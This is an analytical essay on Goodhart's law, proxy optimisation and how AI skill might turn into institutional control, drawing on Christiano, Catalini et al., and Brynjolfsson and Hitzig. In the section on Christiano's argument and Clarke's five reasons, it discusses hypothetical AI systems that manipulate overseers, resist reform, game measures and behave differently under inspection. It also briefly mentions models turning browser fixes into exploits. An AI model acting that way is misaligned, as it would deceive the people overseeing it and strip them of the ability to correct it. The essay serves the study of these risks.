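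The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when a relationship found in ordinary conditions fails in unusual ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a damage forecast based on its readings in ordinary winds will be wrong in a hurricane.

In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal. Students at the front of a class typically get better grades, but moving the weakest students there will probably not make them better students.

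In the adversarial variant, people respond to the measure in ways that serve their own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill and left the country with more cobras than before.

The size of the error matters as much as its cause. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case where the measure equals the goal plus an error (*M* = *G* + *ξ*). If the error follows a bell curve, optimising the measure brings diminishing benefits. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme successes, the highest scores go with worse results, so optimising further does harm.

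One reason to expect more trouble from AI than from people using the same measure is that AI can search through more plans. Suppose one plan in a million gets an enormous score because of a flaw in the scoring. Someone who considers 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of finding it, while a program that searches a million has a 63% chance, and will choose that plan if it finds it.

### What the measure leaves out

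Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, used this idea to explain why firms so often pay fixed wages, which had long puzzled economists because theory suggested that firms should reward results. When an employee has several tasks, a bonus for one makes them work harder at it but draws effort from the others. If the others matter enough and the employer can't measure them, a fixed wage can be best, even when the available measure is good and the employee responds strongly to incentives.

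Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours a week preparing pupils for tests and 20 hours encouraging their curiosity, which nobody can measure. An hour on curiosity is worth three times as much to the school as an hour on test preparation. Each step up in a bonus for test results leads her to spend ten more hours on test preparation and, because she gets tired, five fewer on curiosity.

| Bonus | Hours on tests | Hours on curiosity | Value to the school |
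|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 + 3 × 20 = 80 |
| One step | 30 | 15 | 30 + 3 × 15 = 75 |
| Two steps | 40 | 10 | 40 + 3 × 10 = 70 |
| Four steps | 60 | 0 | 60 + 3 × 0 = 60 |

With the largest bonus, the teacher works 50% longer and triples the time she spends on tests, but the value of her work falls by a quarter. A head teacher who saw only the test results would think the bonus was a great success. The bonus would increase the value of her work if curiosity were worth less than twice as much as test preparation.

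The teacher's hours are limited, so time she spends preparing students for tests comes out of time she could spend encouraging their curiosity. A school could run more copies of an AI tutor to do both, but its budget is also limited, and spending on test preparation produces results that the head teacher can show to parents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result in 2020, which Neth discusses in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If resources are limited and a proxy leaves out some features that use them, maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. For example, an academic department that maximises its number of publications will stop spending time on originality.

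Whether maximising a score leaves people worse off depends on where they started. In one of Neth's examples, a world's value is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. A crude target may therefore help a badly run institution but damage one that was already balancing things it couldn't measure.

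### Christiano's argument

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies this worry to society as a whole. Part I assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. The argument has five premises.

1. Goals that people can measure over short periods are already easier to pursue. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants takes an understanding of why an answer would be good, which trial and error can't supply.
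2. Machine learning widens this difference, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies. It also strengthens institutions' existing preference for measurable goals.
3. Human reasoning gradually becomes weak compared with methods developed by trial and error.
4. People try to harness those methods by building proxies for what they care about, but the proxies eventually come apart from the goals. Police might first raise the public's sense of security by preventing crime, and later by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.
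5. People can repair the proxies for a while, but society becomes too complex for them to do this by reasoning alone. They hand the repairs to systems that also pursue measurable targets, and in the end many such systems work against any large attempt at reform.

Christiano concludes that easily measured goals, rather than human intentions, would determine where society goes. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

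The first two premises have held up fairly well. AI can now out-persuade champion debaters, and persuasion is the skill the campaign needs, but no comparable test shows whether AI can help Bob reach a wise decision. The fifth premise is much harder to support, because institutions have been fixing bad measures for as long as they have used them. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because they would have no alternative to the systems they relied on and those systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

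### Three objections and the replies

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best way to meet a goal within a set of constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a diet by common sense. An early critic of the argument, who gave this example, thinks people usually try new methods on everything, notice where they fail and stop.

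Institutions also have better ways to repair a measure than common sense. Manheim lists several, including combining different measures, keeping a measure secret, choosing it only after people have acted, varying the weights at random and adding human judgement. An employer can also set a minimum standard instead of rewarding ever-higher scores. AI researchers use some of these methods. They discovered the padded medical answers by having judges compare answers without the checklist.

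Defenders of Christiano's argument replied that the simplex algorithm only gave advice. Dantzig could decline to drink the vinegar, whereas an AI system that acts on its own may do damage before anyone checks, and its mistakes may be less obvious. One defender added that the argument concerns a future in which AI runs perhaps 90% of the economy, which has no close historical precedent. This is a fair point, but the lack of a precedent can't count in the argument's favour either.

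The critic's second objection was that machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s, yet nothing of the kind seemed to be happening. The replies pointed to biased algorithms and social media. Clarke cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that systems trained to maximise clicks make users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Clarke also cited biased predictive policing as an example, but the AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, doubted that it fits. Shah argued that people might choose the algorithm even after careful thought if it lowered both crime and costs and the officers it replaced were biased too. Clarke accepted the point but added that such a choice might also entrench the algorithm.

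Third, the critic asked why anyone should single out ease of measurement, since AI also did badly where data were scarce or where it had to understand causes. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure, but AI has at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. A defender replied that AI would probably overcome these other weaknesses in time, and that the weakness most likely to persist was doing what people measure instead of what they mean.

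The GDP example shows why any account of what AI learns easily should include conditions such as repeatability alongside measurement. But the difference between a score and a goal deserves separate attention because it can hide a system's failures. A system that misunderstands causes will usually get worse scores, which gives its owner both a warning and a reason to fix it. When a system exploits a bad measure, its scores improve, so its owner has to check something other than the score to discover the problem.

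Clarke's own essay is mainly about whether people could reverse the process once they had noticed it. It gives five reasons why they might not:

- an institution that gives up AI on its own falls behind its competitors;
- people who profit from the systems influence the regulators;
- the measurable results look good, so it is hard to prove that anything is wrong;
- people come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them;
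- the systems themselves resist, by manipulation if nothing else.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The Māori were at first better off in absolute terms, but by 1872 the British had much of the power over the country's future.

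This shows that a group can lose control through trades that seem sensible at the time. It is weaker evidence about bad measures, because the British were a rival people with their own aims from the start. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and notes that optimising a measure isn't always disastrous. Pressure on academics to publish has distorted research, but universities still do much important work, and it isn't obvious that a better system exists.

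The two sides agree that repair depends on noticing the problem. Neth considers the rule that people should stop optimising a proxy as soon as things get worse. The rule would work if people could tell when that happened, but some harms are hard to measure, others appear late, and unrelated events can hide them. How well the critic's lessons from history apply to AI therefore depends on how hard it is to check whether things have got worse.

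### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around that cost. They rank tasks by how hard they are to automate, from *i* = 0 to *i* = 1. The cost to automate a task is

*c*_A = *i* / *K*

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. A firm uses AI when this cost is below a person's wage, *w*. The cost to verify is

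*c*_H = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *t* is how long it takes for the true result to emerge and *S* is the checker's stock of experience. Waiting counts as a cost because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until the result is known. A firm has the work checked if this cost is below *B*, the most it is willing to pay for checking.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI agents can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose that, of ten tasks in an economy, AI can do seven affordably and people can afford to check five, but only four are in both groups. The gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The share of tasks that AI can do affordably but people can't afford to check is larger, at 0.3, because the gap also subtracts the one checkable task that AI can't do affordably.

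Comparing each of the two costs with its limit gives four zones. Catalini and colleagues discuss venture capital themselves, but the placement of the other jobs in the table is rough.

| Zone | Affordable to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Payroll clerk, whose totals have to match the records |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Venture capital investor, whose choices take years to prove right or wrong |
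| Human artisan | No | Yes | Plumber, whose customer can see whether the pipe still leaks |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Diplomat, whose results may remain in dispute for decades |

As computing gets cheaper, jobs move out of the lower two rows. A good enough robot would move the plumber into the safe zone. An AI that could conduct plausible negotiations would move the diplomat into the runaway zone, because it would be just as hard to tell whether the negotiations had gone well.

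In the model, checking can also become more expensive over time. People build up experience by doing routine work and lose it at a steady rate. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nothing replaces that practice, the stock of experience eventually halves and the cost of checking each task doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They also describe a trap for the remaining experts, whose corrections become training data for the systems that will replace them.

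The damage depends on how much work is both unchecked and misdirected. In the ten-task example, AI does seven tasks and nobody checks three of them, or 43%. If a tenth of the AI's work departs from what people wanted, and those mistakes are spread evenly, about 4% of its work is both misdirected and unchecked. In practice, mistakes would probably build up in the unchecked tasks. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while people get less and less of what they wanted.

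### Whether checking has to stay expensive

The model depends on human checking staying scarce while AI gets cheaper, but that scarcity is partly a matter of definition. When a check becomes automatic, as with a unit test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as ordinary measurable work. Human verification then covers only what machines can't yet check, so it will look expensive however much checking improves. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities used software to certify the enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, and people had to vet only the statement and the tools.

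The claim about lost experience also depends on wages. In the basic model, wages are fixed and less experience makes checking more expensive. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so the same formula makes checking more expensive when the checker has more experience. Each result could be true of different jobs, but the model doesn't show that losing junior work must make checking more expensive.

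Checking doesn't have to grow in proportion to output. If a person inspects 300 randomly chosen insurance decisions out of a million and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the million are wrong. The same sample size would be enough for a billion decisions. Sampling works much less well for rare disasters, since ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million inspections. It also fails when an inspector can't recognise a mistake or when a system behaves differently under inspection.

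Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI's work, the obvious way to spend less on checking, produces false confidence because the two AIs tend to share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of its reports. If a checker independently misses a tenth of those mistakes, 1% of all reports still contain a serious mistake after checking. If the checker has similar training and misses 60% of them, 6% do, but a manager who assumes the checker is independent will still believe it is 1%. The firm might then deploy more AI because its checks seem to be working.

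This danger is real, but its size has to be measured. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors greatly increase the harm, but they do not estimate by how much. A firm could make the errors less alike by buying its checker from a different developer or training it differently. It could also plant known mistakes and count how many the checker finds. In the medical training experiments, a stronger judge credited far fewer false claims than a weak one, although both were AIs.

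An AI checker can also help when a person makes the final decision. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is often much easier than finding it, as commenters on Wentworth's essay said of software security. An AI could search a long contract for harmful clauses and show a lawyer the ones it finds. She would still miss any that the AI overlooked, but she could catch the others without reading the whole contract.

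No checker, human or AI, can shorten the wait for some results. An AI reviewer can examine a venture capital fund's reasoning in a minute, but it can't observe today what the fund's companies will be worth in ten years. The assumption that checking is hard is weakest for mathematics and much of programming, and strongest for work like venture investing, where even an honest and capable checker can only give an opinion.

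### How a score can buy authority

If people in charge can see only the score, they will give money and authority to whoever has the best one, so regressional error affects who gets power. A police department that promotes the officers with the steepest falls in recorded crime will tend to promote those whose figures most overstate the real fall. If some officers manipulate their figures and others don't, it will promote more of the manipulators. They then command other officers and may help decide how the department records crime.

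An adviser can gain power without any change in the rules. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an official who can check fewer cases leaves more real authority to her adviser. They assumed that she defers because the adviser is well informed and its aims don't conflict too badly with hers. An adviser with a high enough score can get the same deference even if it isn't well informed and its aims conflict badly with hers.

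People who lose control may not notice, because the usual signs of control can improve. Christiano contrasts an easy goal, increasing one's wealth on paper, with a harder one, increasing one's effective control over resources. He imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. The investors' accounts would be accurate even though they had lost the power to direct their own money.

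Control can also shift when the goal is met. If a city's inspection software finds more violations per visit, the council may extend the vendor's contract to building permits and fire safety. Buildings may really become safer. But if the council has dismissed the inspectors who could check whether they have, it can no longer judge the vendor's work and would have little basis for rejecting the vendor's next proposal.

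Making sellers pay for failures would weaken the link between a misleadingly high score and power. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance to give firms a reason to spend more on checking. They expect this to favour companies with enough money to cover large losses and enough good data to check work cheaply, and the best experts may gather in a few of them. Those companies would then have a lot of control, because a hospital or bank might be unable to use an AI system it couldn't insure.

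Legal liability works slowly when results take years to appear. An AI system that picks investments for a venture capital fund could report rising valuations for years before anyone sold a company. Investors would see an excellent record and might put in more money. If the valuations later proved wrong, a court could order compensation, but the system would already have decided which companies got the money to grow.

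## What turns skill into control

Chess programs have matched the world's best players since 1997 and are now far stronger, but their skill has not given them control of any institution. People still run the chess federations, write the rules and award the titles. AI has mastered newer games with as little effect. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best AI models struggled to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but six months later won more than 90% of their games at its base difficulty.

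Under step 3 of the argument, whoever gains a lead through skill also gains control over decisions. This step needs further conditions, because a company that owned the only strong chess program could win every game and still have no say over anything else.

### Five conditions

Chess lacks five things that could help turn skill into control.

- A high score brings money, force or authority. A bank that predicts more accurately which borrowers will repay makes more profit, whereas a program that wins a chess game gets a point.
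- Rivals can't copy or buy the skill. Anyone can download Stockfish for free, so a player who trains with it gains nothing on opponents who do the same.
- Success yields data or capital for further success. A bank with more borrowers sees more loans repaid or not, and can learn from them. AlphaZero produced its own training games, so it didn't need to beat anyone else to get data.
- Someone lets the system act. A person or organisation with formal authority has to carry out the system's choices or allow it to carry them out itself.
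- The skill carries over to other fields. DeepMind used reinforcement learning again for mathematics, but AlphaZero's knowledge of chess openings doesn't help anyone prove a theorem.

Online poker meets the first condition because players keep score in money. But poker sites ban programs from playing, other people can build similar programs, and players who keep losing quit.

Some routes to control need only a few of the five. A thief doesn't need permission to break into a computer. A general who commands the best military AI for just one week might seize a government in that time, even if the lead would never have grown. Money earned in one field can also buy influence in another where the skill is useless.

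The third condition is stricter than it sounds, because reinvesting profits doesn't by itself widen a lead. Suppose one company has yearly revenue of $110 million, its rival has $100 million, and both grow by 50% a year. After ten years, the first company is still only 10% larger. If better data let it grow by 60% a year, it would be about twice as large as its rival (1.1 × (1.6/1.5)¹⁰ ≈ 2.1). But extra data may not help that much. With the parameter value that Farboodi and colleagues chose to illustrate their model, doubling the data makes AI only about 15% more productive.

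### Code

Code meets the conditions better than chess does.

| Condition | Chess | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Brings money, force or authority | Hardly | Yes, through software sales, AI development and cyberattacks |
| Hard to copy | No, strong programs are free | For some months |
| Success helps produce more success | Hardly | Probably, through revenue and users' feedback |
| Someone lets the system act | Only on the board | Increasingly, mostly with a person involved |
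| Carries over to other fields | The training method does | Yes, wherever people work with software |

Programming is more likely than most other skills to concentrate power, because people use it to build AI and to attack and defend computer systems. A company whose AI programs well might use that AI to improve its next model, and a successful attacker can act inside an organisation without anyone's consent.

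An attacker may not need the best AI, though. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Many criminals could afford that, which makes the attack dangerous but gives none of them much of a lead over the others.

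Breaking into an institution's systems is also not enough to control it. Someone who steals a hospital's records can embarrass or blackmail it, but the staff still decide whom to treat. To control what the hospital does, the intruder would have to keep access, understand how the hospital works and prevent the staff from going back to paper records.

### How long rivals take to catch up

GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the values that training produced, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. The best closed models are available only through their developers, so the time it takes an open model to match them is a rough measure of how long their lead lasts.

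*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The overall lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model.

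Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry compared GLM 5.3 with earlier closed models and found a gap of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports 4 to 7 months for two other open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

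The answer also depends on where one starts counting. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reports that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only when Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was just 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis started from an old closed model and counted forward until an open one caught up, while Raschka started from the open model and counted back to the first closed one with the same score. The two counts don't conflict, because Llama was already well past GPT-3.5 Turbo when it came out. SemiAnalysis's count is more useful to a company that wants to know how long it will have a skill to itself.

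A few months can be a large lead when AI is improving quickly. METR's latest time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If open models lagged closed ones by 93 days on such tasks, they could handle tasks only about 55% as long. With a lag of six and a half months, the figure would be 29%. Many customers would accept that gap for a lower price, but it could matter much more in a contest with one winner, such as a race between an attacker and a defender to find the same security hole. If closed models find such holes months before open ones do, defenders with access to closed models have that long to fix them.

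These lags may understate the AI companies' lead. Raschka counts from the day the public could use a closed model, and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that used a model internally for three months before releasing it would be about six months ahead of people who rely on open models.

Downloading a model doesn't provide the computers to run it, either. In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) describes how Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Open weights take some control from the model's developer, but some of that control may go to whoever owns the data centres.

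Customers could make the lead last longer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, whereas the developer of a downloaded model may never see such feedback. It also predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, and that success there will attract more investment in specialised open models. Early success could then help both kinds of developer improve their models, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

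### AI that helps to build AI

The lead would probably last longest if AI could improve AI without waiting for people. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 safety report on the model of that name, found no significant speedup of AI research from end to end. It said AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, sounded more impressed a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also cites figures from the October report. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but around 88% of code changes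 still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Making one part of a job faster may do little for the whole. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times as fast. The project still takes 60% + 8% = 68% of the original time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers and interpret results.

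Neither statement is a neutral measurement. A company has reason to avoid alarm in a safety report, and the leader of a model's development has reason to make its progress sound rapid. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but more computing power could speed up releases even if AI contributed nothing to the research, and Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

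Results from independent tests are closer to the October report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs.

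People can give AI authority before it can do the whole job. In *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, Faisal (2026) reports that agents at DeepMind decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and manage part of the computing budget. The lab hasn't said how large that part is. It keeps the agents' reasoning visible to people, and Kavukcuoglu says full recursive self-improvement is still far away.

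The 88% figure is therefore weaker evidence of control than it seems. An engineer who steers a code change may have decided what it was for, which gives her real authority over the result. Or she may only have answered the agent's questions, perhaps after it had already chosen what to do. DeepMind can take the computing budget back, but its managers would need to know which experiments they would have chosen instead.

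### Recording local knowledge

Control can also shift when nobody has a lead. The chapter *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, National Bureau of Economic Research, 2025) starts from an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. Hayek held that a central planner could never run an economy efficiently, because much of the knowledge needed is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words. On this view, a shopkeeper who knows which customer likes peppermint ice cream should decide what to order.

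AI weakens this argument in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into records that headquarters can read, by learning from sales data, transcripts and the habits of skilled workers. It also lets headquarters use far more records than a roomful of managers could read. The person on the spot then loses an advantage, and central control becomes easier.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager can put effort into things that no contract specifies, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the café, she can use that knowledge even if she falls out with headquarters, which strengthens her bargaining position and gives her a reason to learn more. If headquarters owns the café but can't access her knowledge, it can't run the café well without her. Headquarters then gains nothing from ownership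 and the manager loses her incentive, so local ownership produces more.

Once headquarters can own the knowledge too, it can coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that averages what each one adds over every order in which they could join. The parts of a manager's incentive that depend on ownership are then λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it is the owner, so central ownership is sure to produce more if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

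λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Central ownership may still be better below that threshold if headquarters' own effort matters a lot.

A larger chain also has to process all that information. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

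Suppose there are 21 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can handle seven of them, coordination has to make managers' effort more than 4.65 times as valuable. If AI lets it handle all 21, the threshold falls to 1.55.

This mechanism works even if every company rents the same AI. Neither of two competing café chains gains an advantage over the other, but managers in both lose authority to their headquarters. The mechanism also depends more on records than on scores. A hospital group could collect its doctors' notes and decide staffing centrally even while people still disagreed about which care was best.

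The model assumes the parties choose the ownership arrangement together and share the gains. In practice, a manager who expects to lose the right to decide because of the records has good reason to withhold some of what she knows. Headquarters may need her cooperation at first, but perhaps not after it has a few years of data.

### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their best evidence on autonomy comes from the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

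Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. By 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically, and managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock. These cases match the mechanism closely. Both companies needed only enough information in one place to make local discretion look wasteful, not AI that was better than people at running a shop.

The figures on concentration cover far more companies but are harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

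Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, which fits the prediction. But successful firms can also afford more technology, and mergers, cheaper transport or weak competition law could also have made industries more concentrated. The growth has been mainly in sales, with less change in the number of employees. None of this shows how much a shop manager is allowed to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose testing whether firms centralise decisions after adopting AI, which would provide much better evidence.

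In the one direct trial of AI management they cite, Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small online shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. That result is from 2025 and may be out of date. In any case, a chain could centralise decisions and still have people at headquarters make them.

### What keeps decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several conditions that favour decentralisation. Some knowledge never gets into the records, such as what a nurse notices in a patient's face. AI also has less data on rare cases, and a decision-maker on the spot may do better during upheaval or rapid innovation. Even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some choices to local systems, because signals take time to travel. For example, a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth before steering around a rock.

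Recorded knowledge can also spread beyond headquarters. If an independent café can rent headquarters' expertise in buying or forecasting, it has less need to belong to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but expect central control to prevail where the value of one decision depends heavily on other decisions. A railway would therefore be a better candidate for centralisation than a group of restaurants with different menus.

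Law and custom can also keep skill from turning into control. Privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, competition authorities can block mergers, and licensing rules can require a pilot or doctor to make the decision. People may also prefer a human judge. The legal barriers last only as long as governments keep them, and concentration can affect whether they do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that large firms have more capacity to lobby, and that companies whose AI handles search and news summaries can influence public debate. A company that selects the news might gain some power over an election without trying to, while a retailer could centralise every shop and gain none.

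### Where the profit goes

Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite of the prediction in step 3. They argue that when AI makes measurable work cheap, profit moves to whatever is still scarce. People who do complex but measurable work see their pay fall towards the cost of computing, however prestigious the work used to be. The gains go to those who can check results, prove where work came from or insure it against failure, and to people whose value lies in status, human connection or coordination.

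Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract: $900 for drafting and $100 for a partner to check the contract and take responsibility for it. If every firm gets an AI that drafts for $10, competition will push the price of drafting down to about $10. Even if the partner's fee stays at $100, it goes from 10% of the bill to 91%. Getting much better at drafting has not made any of the firms powerful.

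The result changes if only one firm has the AI. That firm can charge slightly less than $900 for drafting and keep nearly all the savings. Catalini and colleagues' argument therefore depends on competition in measurable work. The short lag of open models is good evidence of such competition, but the longer lag in cybersecurity and any private lead that AI companies have count against it.

Catalini and colleagues also think AI could let one person operate at the scale of a traditional startup. Small firms might then challenge large ones, contrary to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction. But a company with one employee can still have enormous sales, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such companies could continue the trend towards concentration. If the number of firms grows while a few take most of the revenue, counting firms or employees would be a misleading way to judge who has control.

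Profit from unmeasured work may not stay with the people who do it now. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to keep turning new areas into data, so work that is scarce today may be measurable and cheap in a few years. Companies that did well in measurable work may also have a head start in checking and insurance, which could give them influence over the firms they insure. For example, an insurer that has used AI to handle a million claims has a record of which ones later went wrong, which a newcomer with the same AI lacks.

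## Advertising and trading, two markets with a clear score

Online advertising and financial trading both produce enormous numbers of scores quickly, mostly in money. If skill at a well-scored task readily led to control, these markets should have been among the first where it did. Advertising has powerful companies, but a US court found that one of them, Google, had kept its position partly by illegal means that had little to do with predicting clicks. In trading, competitors quickly erode much of the profit a skilled program can find.

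### How an advertising auction works

When someone opens an app or a web page, an auction usually decides which advertisement to show. Suppose two advertisers pay only when somebody clicks. Advertiser A bids $2.00 a click and B bids $1.20. The platform predicts that 1% of people shown A's advertisement will click on it, and 2% for B's. It ranks them by

bid × predicted click rate

which is what it would expect to earn from each showing if the winner paid its full bid. Over a thousand showings, that is 10 × $2.00 = $20 for A and 20 × $1.20 = $24 for B, so B wins with the lower bid. In one common design, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. B has to match A's $20 with 20 expected clicks, so it pays $1.00 a click.

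If the platform had predicted 1.5% for B, B's total would have been $18, and A would have won and paid $1.80 a click. With the same bids, A wins the space whenever the prediction for B is below about 1.67%.

A platform that charges by the click loses money when it mispredicts click rates. If B's true rate is 2% but the platform predicts 1.5%, it shows A's ad and earns $18 per thousand showings instead of the $20 it would have earned from B. If B's true rate is 1% but the platform predicts 2%, it shows B's ad and earns $10 from ten clicks at $1.00 each, instead of the $18 it would have earned from A at $1.20 a click. The platform therefore has a reason to predict well, and it can check its predictions against the clicks it records.

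However, the platform can earn more if it underestimates the winner's click rate. Suppose B's true rate is 2% and the platform predicts 1.7%. B still wins, but now pays $20 / 17, or about $1.18 a click, and its 20 clicks bring in $23.53. B would notice the higher price, but couldn't tell whether the prediction had changed or A had raised its bid.

Google's exchange for advertising space on websites switched in 2019 to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays what it bid. Buyers still need predictions to decide how much showing an ad is worth.

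### Letting the platform choose the bids

In automated bidding, the advertiser states a goal and the platform sets the price each time the ad is shown. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells automated tools under the name Advantage+.

Suppose a shop wants as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $30 each. For every showing, the platform predicts the chance *p* that it will lead to a sale and bids

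*m* × $30 × *p*

where *m* is a multiplier that starts at 1. It bids 3 cents to reach someone with a 0.1% chance of buying, and 12 cents for someone with a 0.4% chance. Since winners often pay less than they bid, sales might cost only $24 each on average. The platform can then raise *m* and buy more showings until the average approaches $30. If the shop's daily budget is running out too early, it lowers *m*.

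The shop still sets the goal and can stop the campaign at any time, but the platform now decides who sees the advertisement, what each showing is worth and, usually, how many sales to report. No employee could price thousands of showings a minute, so it makes sense for the shop to hand this over. However, the platform may also be bidding for the shop's competitors in the same auction, and it receives the auction's revenue.

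### Meta's gains from better predictions

Meta's largest advertising model is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. It learns from how people interact with ads and ordinary posts on Meta's apps, then passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. Billions of interactions take place every day, but clicks and conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or sign-up) are rare. Meta credits GEM with increasing conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025.

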